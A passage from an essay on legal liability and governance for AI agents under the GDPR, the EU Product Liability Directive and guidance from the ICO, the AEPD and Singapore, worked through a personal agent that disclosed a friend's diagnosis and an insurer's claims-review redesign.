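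She won €7,000 at first instance. A higher court then ruled for Russmedia, finding that it had merely hosted someone else's content. The Court of Justice held that the company was a controller of the data in the advertisement, along with the person who had posted it. Russmedia published advertisements for its own commercial purposes and organised how they appeared. Its terms of use also let it copy, change, distribute and remove the content as it liked.

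The Court required such a website, before publishing advertisements, to identify those that contain sensitive data and verify whether the advertiser is the person they describe. If not, it must refuse to publish unless the advertiser can show that the person explicitly consented or that another exception in Article 9 applies. The rules that shield hosting companies from liability for their users' content do not release it from these duties.

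An agent's supplier would stress the differences between the two cases. Russmedia made the advertisement available to anyone on the internet, while Nora's agent wrote to one restaurant. The Court was concerned about strangers copying sensitive data beyond anyone's control, which is much less likely here. A private message also deserves more confidentiality than an advertisement, so a duty to inspect every message could itself do harm.

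In another respect the supplier's case is weaker than Russmedia's. Russmedia did not write the advertisement or choose the photographs, whereas Nora's agent selected Daniel's diagnosis from thousands of messages and put it in a sentence. The agent had to process the text to write it, so checking it for another person's health data would not mean reading anything new. *Russmedia* also shows that a supplier gives a court a reason to call it a controller if its terms reserve the right to use customers' content for its own purposes.

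The table shows how the roles would probably fall in different versions of the example.

| What happens | Nora | The supplier |
|---|---|---|
| The agent books a dinner with friends through the supplier's online service | Exempt | Probably a controller |
| The supplier trains its models on her messages | Exempt | Controller of the training |
| The agent writes to clients of Nora's catering business | Controller | Processor, if it only follows her instructions |
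| The agent posts Daniel's story on a public page at her request | Controller | Possibly a joint controller |
| Nora runs the agent on her own computer and the supplier receives no data | Exempt | Neither controller nor processor |

In the last case, only the restaurant has to answer to Daniel under the GDPR, and only for what it does with the email after receiving it. Recital 78 only encourages the makers of such software to take data protection into account. An agent that keeps everything on Nora's computer protects her privacy better than an online service, but it leaves Daniel with fewer rights if something goes wrong.

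### What terms of service can exclude

If the supplier is a controller, Daniel can claim compensation from it under Article 82. He hasn't signed anything, so neither the cap on liability nor the warning to check the agent's work applies to him. The supplier also can't use Article 82(5) to recover a share from Nora, because she is neither a controller nor a processor.

The supplier could still rely on its contract with Nora if that contract, like Anthropic's, makes users cover claims arising from what the agent does. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at her expense. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has the same test, and also prevents a company from excluding its duty to provide a service with reasonable care and skill. A clause making Nora pay for the agent's choice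 of words looks unfair under the imbalance test, particularly if she never saw the email. It would look less unfair if she had told the agent to describe Daniel's condition in full.

The new EU Product Liability Directive (2024) goes further. Article 15 forbids manufacturers to limit or exclude their liability for defective products by contract, even if the term is fair. Manufacturers are liable for harm from these products without proof of negligence. The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, including software, whether it runs on the user's device or online. Under one of its recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so notices telling users to check everything would give a supplier little protection.

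Suppose the agent never mentions the raw fish, and Daniel falls seriously ill after the dinner. If the agent was defective, he can claim compensation from the supplier even though he was never its customer. Under Article 13, the supplier cannot use a mistake by Nora or the restaurant to reduce his compensation, since both are third parties. If Nora is injured, her own carelessness can reduce her compensation. Either of them would have to prove the defect and its link to the injury, but a court can presume them when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely.

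The directive does not cover the most common mistakes personal agents make. It compensates for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner does not use professionally. Nora could claim the cost of recovering family photographs that a defective agent deleted. But a recital excludes pure financial loss and breaches of privacy as grounds for a claim in themselves, so she could not recover the price of a flight booked for the wrong week, and Daniel could not claim for the disclosure of his transplant. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

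The directive's protection also depends on national laws, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass. If a country misses that deadline, Nora cannot invoke the directive against a company, though courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. An agent already on sale stays under the old rules, at least until its supplier changes it substantially. The UK is not bound by the directive, and its Consumer Protection Act 1987 was written for physical goods, so it may not cover an agent.

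### Who should govern a personal agent

Liability rules can compensate people after harm occurs, but someone also has to decide beforehand what an agent may do, monitor its behaviour and correct it. In January 2026, the ICO said that making end users solely responsible for creating, applying and maintaining an agent's governance framework would not be "universally applicable or suitable". Members of the public are unlikely to have the knowledge or skills to apply or update such a framework without help. They are also unlikely to be able to fix problems, especially when an agent's speed or tasks make it hard to follow.

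Nora's agent may have made 20 tool calls while she put the kettle on. To prevent the email, she would have needed to know that the agent searched old messages and copied details from them, and that a setting could stop this. Hired professional testers mostly missed a dangerous command even when a permission prompt showed it to them, and Nora has less expertise and saw no prompt.

The ICO's words "sole" and "universally" leave room for some users to take on much of the work, such as a programmer who builds her own agent. The passage comes from a report on future technology, so it creates no duty that the ICO could enforce. But the ICO adds that most people will get their assistants from a company, and that such an assistant may gather extensive information about them and everyone they deal with. The supplier is then in much the same position as the insurer, because it controls the assistant's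 design and knows how it fails.

The regulator's post of 24 November 2026 is more direct about suppliers. Malcolm expects companies that offer consumer agents to build in privacy from the start and to show continually that they comply, including by reducing risks to "the wider public", which would include Daniel. The ICO will act against companies that rush to market without meaningful user controls. Malcolm also accepts that some questions are open. An agent's permissions can change as it works, which may create security risks, and people may not understand what they are authorising. Guidance on these points is due in spring 2027.

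Data protection authorities elsewhere are moving the same way, so far in general terms. The Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide network of these authorities, adopted its *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* in 2025. In November 2026 it adopted another resolution, on agents, which the ICO co-sponsored. Authorities from 80 countries took part in the Brussels meeting, according to LSDI's *GPA 2026*. The new resolution restates that data protection duties apply to agents and stresses human supervision, as LSDI's *IA agentica, la GPA richiama la supervisione umana* reports, but it does not bind companies. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, has also drafted guidelines that cover agents and chatbot memory. Adoption is planned for November, according to Rijo's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots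 and agents* (2026).

A call for human supervision is ambiguous when the agent belongs to a private person. At the insurer, it means paying more reviewers, but in Nora's home, she is the only person available. A supplier could respond by sending her more prompts, using a principle meant to protect people to justify making her responsible again. Malcolm avoids this by emphasizing what the company must build before it sells the product.

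### The cost to users' choice

Strict duties on suppliers may leave users with less capable agents, or none. Some organisations and experts the ICO consulted warned that agents without enough data and tools could do much less, and others wanted agents to have wide access from the start because agents learn from context. A blind user who wants an agent to read and answer all her messages may gain far more from full access than Nora does, and may object to a regulator deciding that the risk is too high for her.

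There is some evidence that this happens. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts after the Irish regulator intervened, and it held back its assistant in Europe until March 2025. Consumer protection and innovation do sometimes conflict, although a panellist at an OECD meeting on consumer policy said they "are not conflicting objectives", as Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *Notebook From Paris* (2026) reports.

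Some duties restrict users' choices more than others. A ban on training with private messages restricts them little, since an agent can read a message to do a job without its supplier training a model on it. A rule that holds back an email containing another person's health data delays Nora by a few seconds. A ban on reading any inbox that contains sensitive data would prevent most of what she uses the agent for, and the blind user would lose even more. The harm from such a ban is a good reason for courts to reject the strictest reading of Article 9, but it does not justify leaving the supplier free to send Daniel's diagnosis to a restaurant. Users' freedom to take risks is also a weaker argument when the risk falls on their friends.

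### What a private user can reasonably do

Users still have a role. Malcolm's post includes steps that the ICO recommends jointly with the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's consumer regulator. Malcolm suggests starting with the agent's most limited mode, checking what it can do without asking, and finding out whether a permission covers one task or lasts until the user withdraws it. Users need not connect every account the agent suggests. They should check what it remembers, review the settings from time to time, and think carefully before giving it information about other people.

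These steps suit a private user because she can take most of them in a few minutes before the agent starts, and they mainly require her to know what she wants. Nora can connect her calendar but leave out her messages, and she can require approval for any payment above £100. If she gives the agent her bank card with no limit because setting one is a nuisance, it is fair that she bears some of the loss when it overspends. But the steps are advice, and a user who skips one has not broken any law. They also work only if the supplier offers the settings, such as one-off permissions, and explains them.

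It would be unreasonable to expect her to test the agent's security, follow its steps as they happen, or predict what it can do by combining her calendar with her messages. She also cannot ask 200 people for their explicit consent before she connects an account, so almost no user can truthfully agree to a clause promising that she has the right to share everyone's data.

The supplier cannot know that Daniel told her about his transplant in confidence, but she does. Another friend might tell everyone he meets about his transplant. The agent could therefore show her the sentence about Daniel before sending the email and ask whether to include it. If she reads it and clicks yes, Daniel has good reason to be angry with her.

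## Assigning responsibility to users and reviewers within limits

Nora can fairly be held responsible for the sentence about Daniel once the agent has shown it to her. Similarly, a reviewer at the insurer can be held responsible for a letter if the insurer shows her the relevant facts, gives her time to read them and lets her refuse. The insurer must remain responsible for everything she has no say in. People who defend named reviewers and people who blame the organisation could probably both accept this arrangement, provided an outsider can check that the insurer follows it.

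### What the ICO expects

The ICO set out much of what it expects in its call for evidence of 8 October 2026. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page document with six themes, each covering a difficulty, the regulator's expectations and the evidence it wants. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that autonomy is no excuse for poor compliance, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026). The ICO wants the level of autonomy to be a deliberate choice.

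The regulator also expects "a clear way to identify when an agent is operating", according to Legal 500. Otherwise an agent's actions can appear under an employee's login. Rijo notes in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (2026) that the ICO has requested evidence on, among other things, logs that record the agent's identity alongside its actions and reveal any tampering. With such a log, an investigator could tell whether the Amazon engineer or her coding agent deleted something.

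The suggestion that organisations register each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions, could go wrong if the insurer registered a reviewer as the owner. She could not change the permissions or withdraw the agent, so registration would only identify someone to blame. The owner should be someone like the head of claims, who has a budget and can switch the agent off. Registration would not make the owner a controller.

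The ICO has seen developers claim that they are controllers only for building, maintaining and securing an agent, and that other companies are responsible for what happens later. But it says that decisions about protocols, permissions and access may show that a company determines the means of processing. A supplier that fixes the permissions and lets the insurer change nothing may therefore share the insurer's responsibility as a controller.

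Neither a contract nor a user's instruction gives a lawful basis for everything an agent goes on to do, so the claims manager's order to start the queue does not justify whatever the agent does with the files. The ICO also wants organisations to assess automated decisions across the whole workflow. One human input in a chain of machine decisions is not necessarily meaningful involvement.

The call for evidence is not binding, and an insurer would not break the law merely by lacking a register of agents. Malcolm confirms that guidance is due in spring 2027. Responses to the call will also feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when enforcing the law. An insurer that follows the expectations now may have to adjust later, but most of the expectations apply duties it already has.

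### What the AEPD's measures take off the reviewer

The AEPD gives controllers several dozen measures to choose from. It warns against piling them up without evidence that each one works, a practice it calls "checkbox security" or "security theatre". One useful test is whether a measure relieves the reviewer of a task she could not do well.

If the decision on autonomy is documented, the reviewer does not have to answer for whether the agent should have been deciding the case at all. The agency wants autonomy to vary with the risk, from running unattended where little can go wrong to compulsory human intervention where a lot can. It also suggests introducing agents gradually, so the insurer could start with spectacles and dental check-ups and add surgery once it has results. If the head of claims signs a dated decision with those results attached, nobody can later say that a reviewer allowed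 the agent to handle surgery claims.

Limits on data and tools prevent errors she could not have seen. The AEPD recommends a list of approved services for each use, fixed formats for what the agent sends to a tool, and no more data than each step needs. In its example of an agent answering email, the step that checks the grammar does not need the recipient's name, and the step that sends the message does not need to analyse the text. The insurer could likewise have the agent write the text of its letters and ordinary software add the address from the policy record, which the agent could not edit. The agent could then neither choose a wrong address nor change the record to match one. If the agent also had no tool for sharing folders, nobody would have to spot two harmless-looking steps that together expose a medical file.

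Requiring human approval only at defined points gives the reviewer a manageable number of decisions instead of 30,000 actions to check. The AEPD's suggested approval points include payments, deletions, sending communications, final decisions in healthcare and unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its remit. If the insurer followed this list literally, all 3,000 letters would need approval again, and the reviewer would be back to spending 42 seconds on each. The insurer therefore has to decide which communications matter most and record its reasons.

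When the insurer can undo an action, the reviewer is no longer the last person who could have prevented the harm. The AEPD asks organisations to assess whether they need to be able to undo an agent's actions, for example where the agent can change personal data. Holding each day's payments and letters until the next morning would give the insurer a few hours to withdraw a bad batch. The AEPD also suggests having a way to restore the previous version of an agent after an update.

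With escalation, the reviewer does not have to watch the agent. Software monitors it and hands control to a person when it detects a problem, such as repeated failed attempts to use a tool or access to health data that the task does not need. The AEPD also recommends circuit breakers, which stop an agent automatically if it gets stuck in a loop or starts opening files in bulk. Someone still has to be available to respond to alerts, so the insurer has to include that time in its staffing.

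In serious cases a second reviewer shares the decision, so a claimant does not depend on one person who may be having a bad day. The AEPD thinks that double checking also keeps reviewers more critical. That seems likely only if each reviewer decides before seeing the other's decision. Otherwise the second reviewer can defer to her colleague's approval as well as the agent's.

Finally, logs show others what happened before the case reached her. The agency wants organisations to record the data, sources and services the agent used and the intermediate steps it took, and to keep the settings needed to rerun a decision. An investigator could then find where the agent misread the surgeon's letter.

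Logs can also harm reviewers. The AEPD warns that they allow detailed profiling of employees, and suggests recording only what is essential, replacing names with codes and setting deletion dates. The insurer needs to know how long reviews take and whether reviewers open the file, but it could look at those figures for the whole team and identify an individual only after an incident.

All of these measures cost money and some will fail, so the AEPD also requires a regular audit of whether human supervision works, wherever that supervision affects the processing.

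### The reviewer's part and management's part

With these measures in place, an employer can fairly hold a reviewer responsible for checking her assigned cases with the time and information she has, and for refusing those that look wrong or asking for more information. The employer can also expect her to report faults, such as an agent that keeps misreading dates, even when she has corrected the case in front of her.

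Management has to choose the agent and set the caseload, because a reviewer cannot negotiate with the supplier or hire more colleagues.

Any process lets some errors through, so somebody also has to decide how many to tolerate. If a staff policy tells reviewers to catch everything, the official tolerance is zero, but at current staffing 52 wrong decisions a day may still get through. The agent's owner should write down the real figure and justify it.

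The owner should also be responsible for stopping the system. A reviewer should be able to hold any case and raise an alarm, but halting 3,000 claims a day delays payments to thousands of people, and few employees would risk that on their own judgement. Agreeing on a threshold for stopping in advance makes the decision easier.

The claims manager, as the agent's user, is responsible for the instructions he gives but not for permissions he cannot see or change. If he tells the agent to refuse every claim above €500 to meet a target, he cannot blame the agent or the reviewers. The ICO has sketched a similar layered arrangement, in which suppliers would build in basic protections, organisations would add limits on information sources and permissions, and individual users would have their own detailed controls.

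The insurer might adopt all this on paper and then quietly raise the caseload, so the division of responsibility should rest on figures a regulator can ask for, such as the number of cases and reviewers on a given day.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote a governance framework specifically for AI agents, which Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, launched at Davos in January 2026. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* (2026) calls it a best-practice guide, and the AEPD cites it as an example that organisations can use when they adapt their own governance. The framework applies whether an organisation builds or buys its agents, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of New Mode AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

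Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* (2026) summarises the framework's four steps. Organisations should assess the risks and limit the agent's powers, ensure human accountability at critical points, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and promote end-user responsibility through transparency and training. Much of this matches the AEPD's list. Fintech News Singapore reports that IMDA also names automation bias as a risk.

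The framework expects organisations to promote "end-user responsibility" by informing and training users. The term sounds like the shift the Spanish agency warns against, but an employee who received neither information nor training can object that her employer did not do its part. Human accountability at critical points is more ambiguous, because it could mean that a named executive answers for the agent or that the nearest reviewer does. A deploying organisation that adopts the framework should specify which.

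The Singapore framework covers more than personal data, so it is useful for agents that handle none, such as one that orders office supplies. It is less useful to an injured claimant because, unlike the GDPR, guidelines of this kind do not give her a right to compensation or put the burden of proof on the organisation. Khatri, Seetoh and Huang (2026), lawyers at Baker McKenzie's Singapore firm, still advise companies to start defining permission boundaries and meaningful oversight immediately.

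### The insurer's process, redesigned

The insurer's agent can keep its queue of 3,000 cases a day, and it would refuse 600 of them in whole or in part. In the redesigned process, people decide every refusal and the agent handles most payments. The 100 most serious refusals, such as those that involve surgery or depend on when an injury began, go to two reviewers who decide separately. Each reviewer records a decision before seeing the agent's, as the physicians did in Chanda and colleagues' study.

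The other figures in the table are also assumptions, including the 150 cases that automated checks hold back. About 120 of these are false alarms, based on the rate Anthropic measured for its own check, and the rest are letters with medical documents attached, which a person must release.

| Cases per day | What the reviewer does | Minutes per review | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ordinary refusals | Reads the file, telephones the claimant if necessary, and decides | 10 | 5,000 |
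| 100 grave refusals | Two reviewers decide separately | 14 | 2,800 |
| 150 cases held by automated checks | Resolves the alarm or releases the document | 6 | 900 |
| 100 payments chosen at random | Compares the payment with the file | 6 | 600 |
| 6 planted wrong refusals | Treats them like any other refusal | 10 | 60 |
| Total | | | 9,360 |

If each reviewer spends six hours a day checking, the insurer needs 26 of them. The seventh hour is for reporting faults, training and resting from the screen.

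At a 2% error rate, the agent makes about 60 errors a day. If these are spread evenly across its decisions, 12 are wrong refusals and 48 are wrong payments. Five reviewers who skim everything miss about ten of the 12 wrong refusals. If the new reviewers catch 90%, about one wrong refusal a day still reaches a claimant.

The insurer would still make about 46 wrong payments a day, because the sample catches only one or two. Total errors would fall only from 52 to about 47. The improvement is that the insurer would bear nearly all of them, since wrong payments cost the insurer and wrong refusals cost claimants. This departs from the AEPD's suggestion that people approve payments before an agent makes them. The insurer would have to record its reasons, hold payments overnight and send large ones to a reviewer.

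Reviewers would normally overturn about 11 refusals a day. The insurer could stop the agent from recommending refusals whenever they overturn more than 20 in one day. Chance alone would trigger this stop about once a year. If the agent's error rate doubled to 4%, the reviewers would overturn about 22 a day, so the stop would usually come within two days. After one confirmed case of a medical document going to the wrong person, the insurer would stop the agent from sending attachments until someone found the cause.

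After a stop, the agent would still pay simple claims, and people would decide the others from the file without its advice. Deciding 600 cases at 14 minutes each would take 8,400 minutes. With the held cases and the payment sample added, the 26 reviewers would fall about 40 cases a day behind. They could manage that for a week, which makes the head of claims more likely to respect the threshold. If the whole agent stopped, the backlog would be far larger, so the insurer also needs what the AEPD calls a contingency plan, perhaps temporary staff or an agreement with another claims company.

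If reviewers overturn fewer refusals, either the agent has improved or the reviewers have stopped checking. The planted errors help to tell which. Over 20 working days the reviewers would see 120 of them, enough to measure their catch rate to within about five percentage points. If they caught fewer than 96 (80%), the owner would have to reduce the caseload, improve the screen or return refusals to handlers. The 90% figure is the least certain part of the design, because real mistakes would be rare.

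If each reviewer costs €50,000 a year, the 21 extra reviewers cost €1.05 million, or €1.40 for each of the 750,000 claims, plus the cost of programming and tests. The insurer would still save 74 of the 100 handlers' salaries, compared with 95 under the present arrangement. This assumes that explicit consent or a law like Germany's lets the agent pay health claims by itself. Without either, people would have to check the other payments too, and at six minutes each the insurer would need about 65 reviewers. It would still save 35 salaries, but a simpler system might then be enough.

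### What the insurer could prove after an incident

Suppose the reviewers miss the wrong refusal of the knee injury claim. The insurer still owes the claimant the money under his policy. But if he complains that a machine decided his claim, the insurer can produce a log showing that two reviewers each had the surgeon's letter open for more than ten minutes, that either could have had the claim paid, and that each recorded a decision before seeing the agent's. The monthly figures show that reviewers overturn the agent's decisions and that they caught 108 of the last 120 planted errors. Uber had no comparable evidence when the Amsterdam court asked what its employees had contributed.

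The same evidence protects the reviewers. At a 90% catch rate, the insurer expects reviewers to miss about one wrong refusal a day, so it could not honestly treat a misread sentence as misconduct. If the log showed that both had approved the refusal within 15 seconds, with the file closed and no backlog, their manager would have reason to ask them for an explanation.

The records can also count against the insurer. Suppose an update from the supplier breaks the agent's check on attachments, and a payment letter that no reviewer saw goes out with another claimant's medical report. The AEPD recommends "golden testing", in which an organisation compares the system's output with a set of known correct results after each change. The insurer's register names the head of claims as the agent's owner, and its test records show that she put the update into use without running that comparison. The regulator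 could easily find negligence, and the claimant whose report was sent to the wrong person would have good evidence for a claim against the insurer.

Under the GDPR, an insurer has to prove that its own failings did not cause the disclosure. If it chose not to keep such records because that seemed safer, it could not prove this even when it had done everything right.
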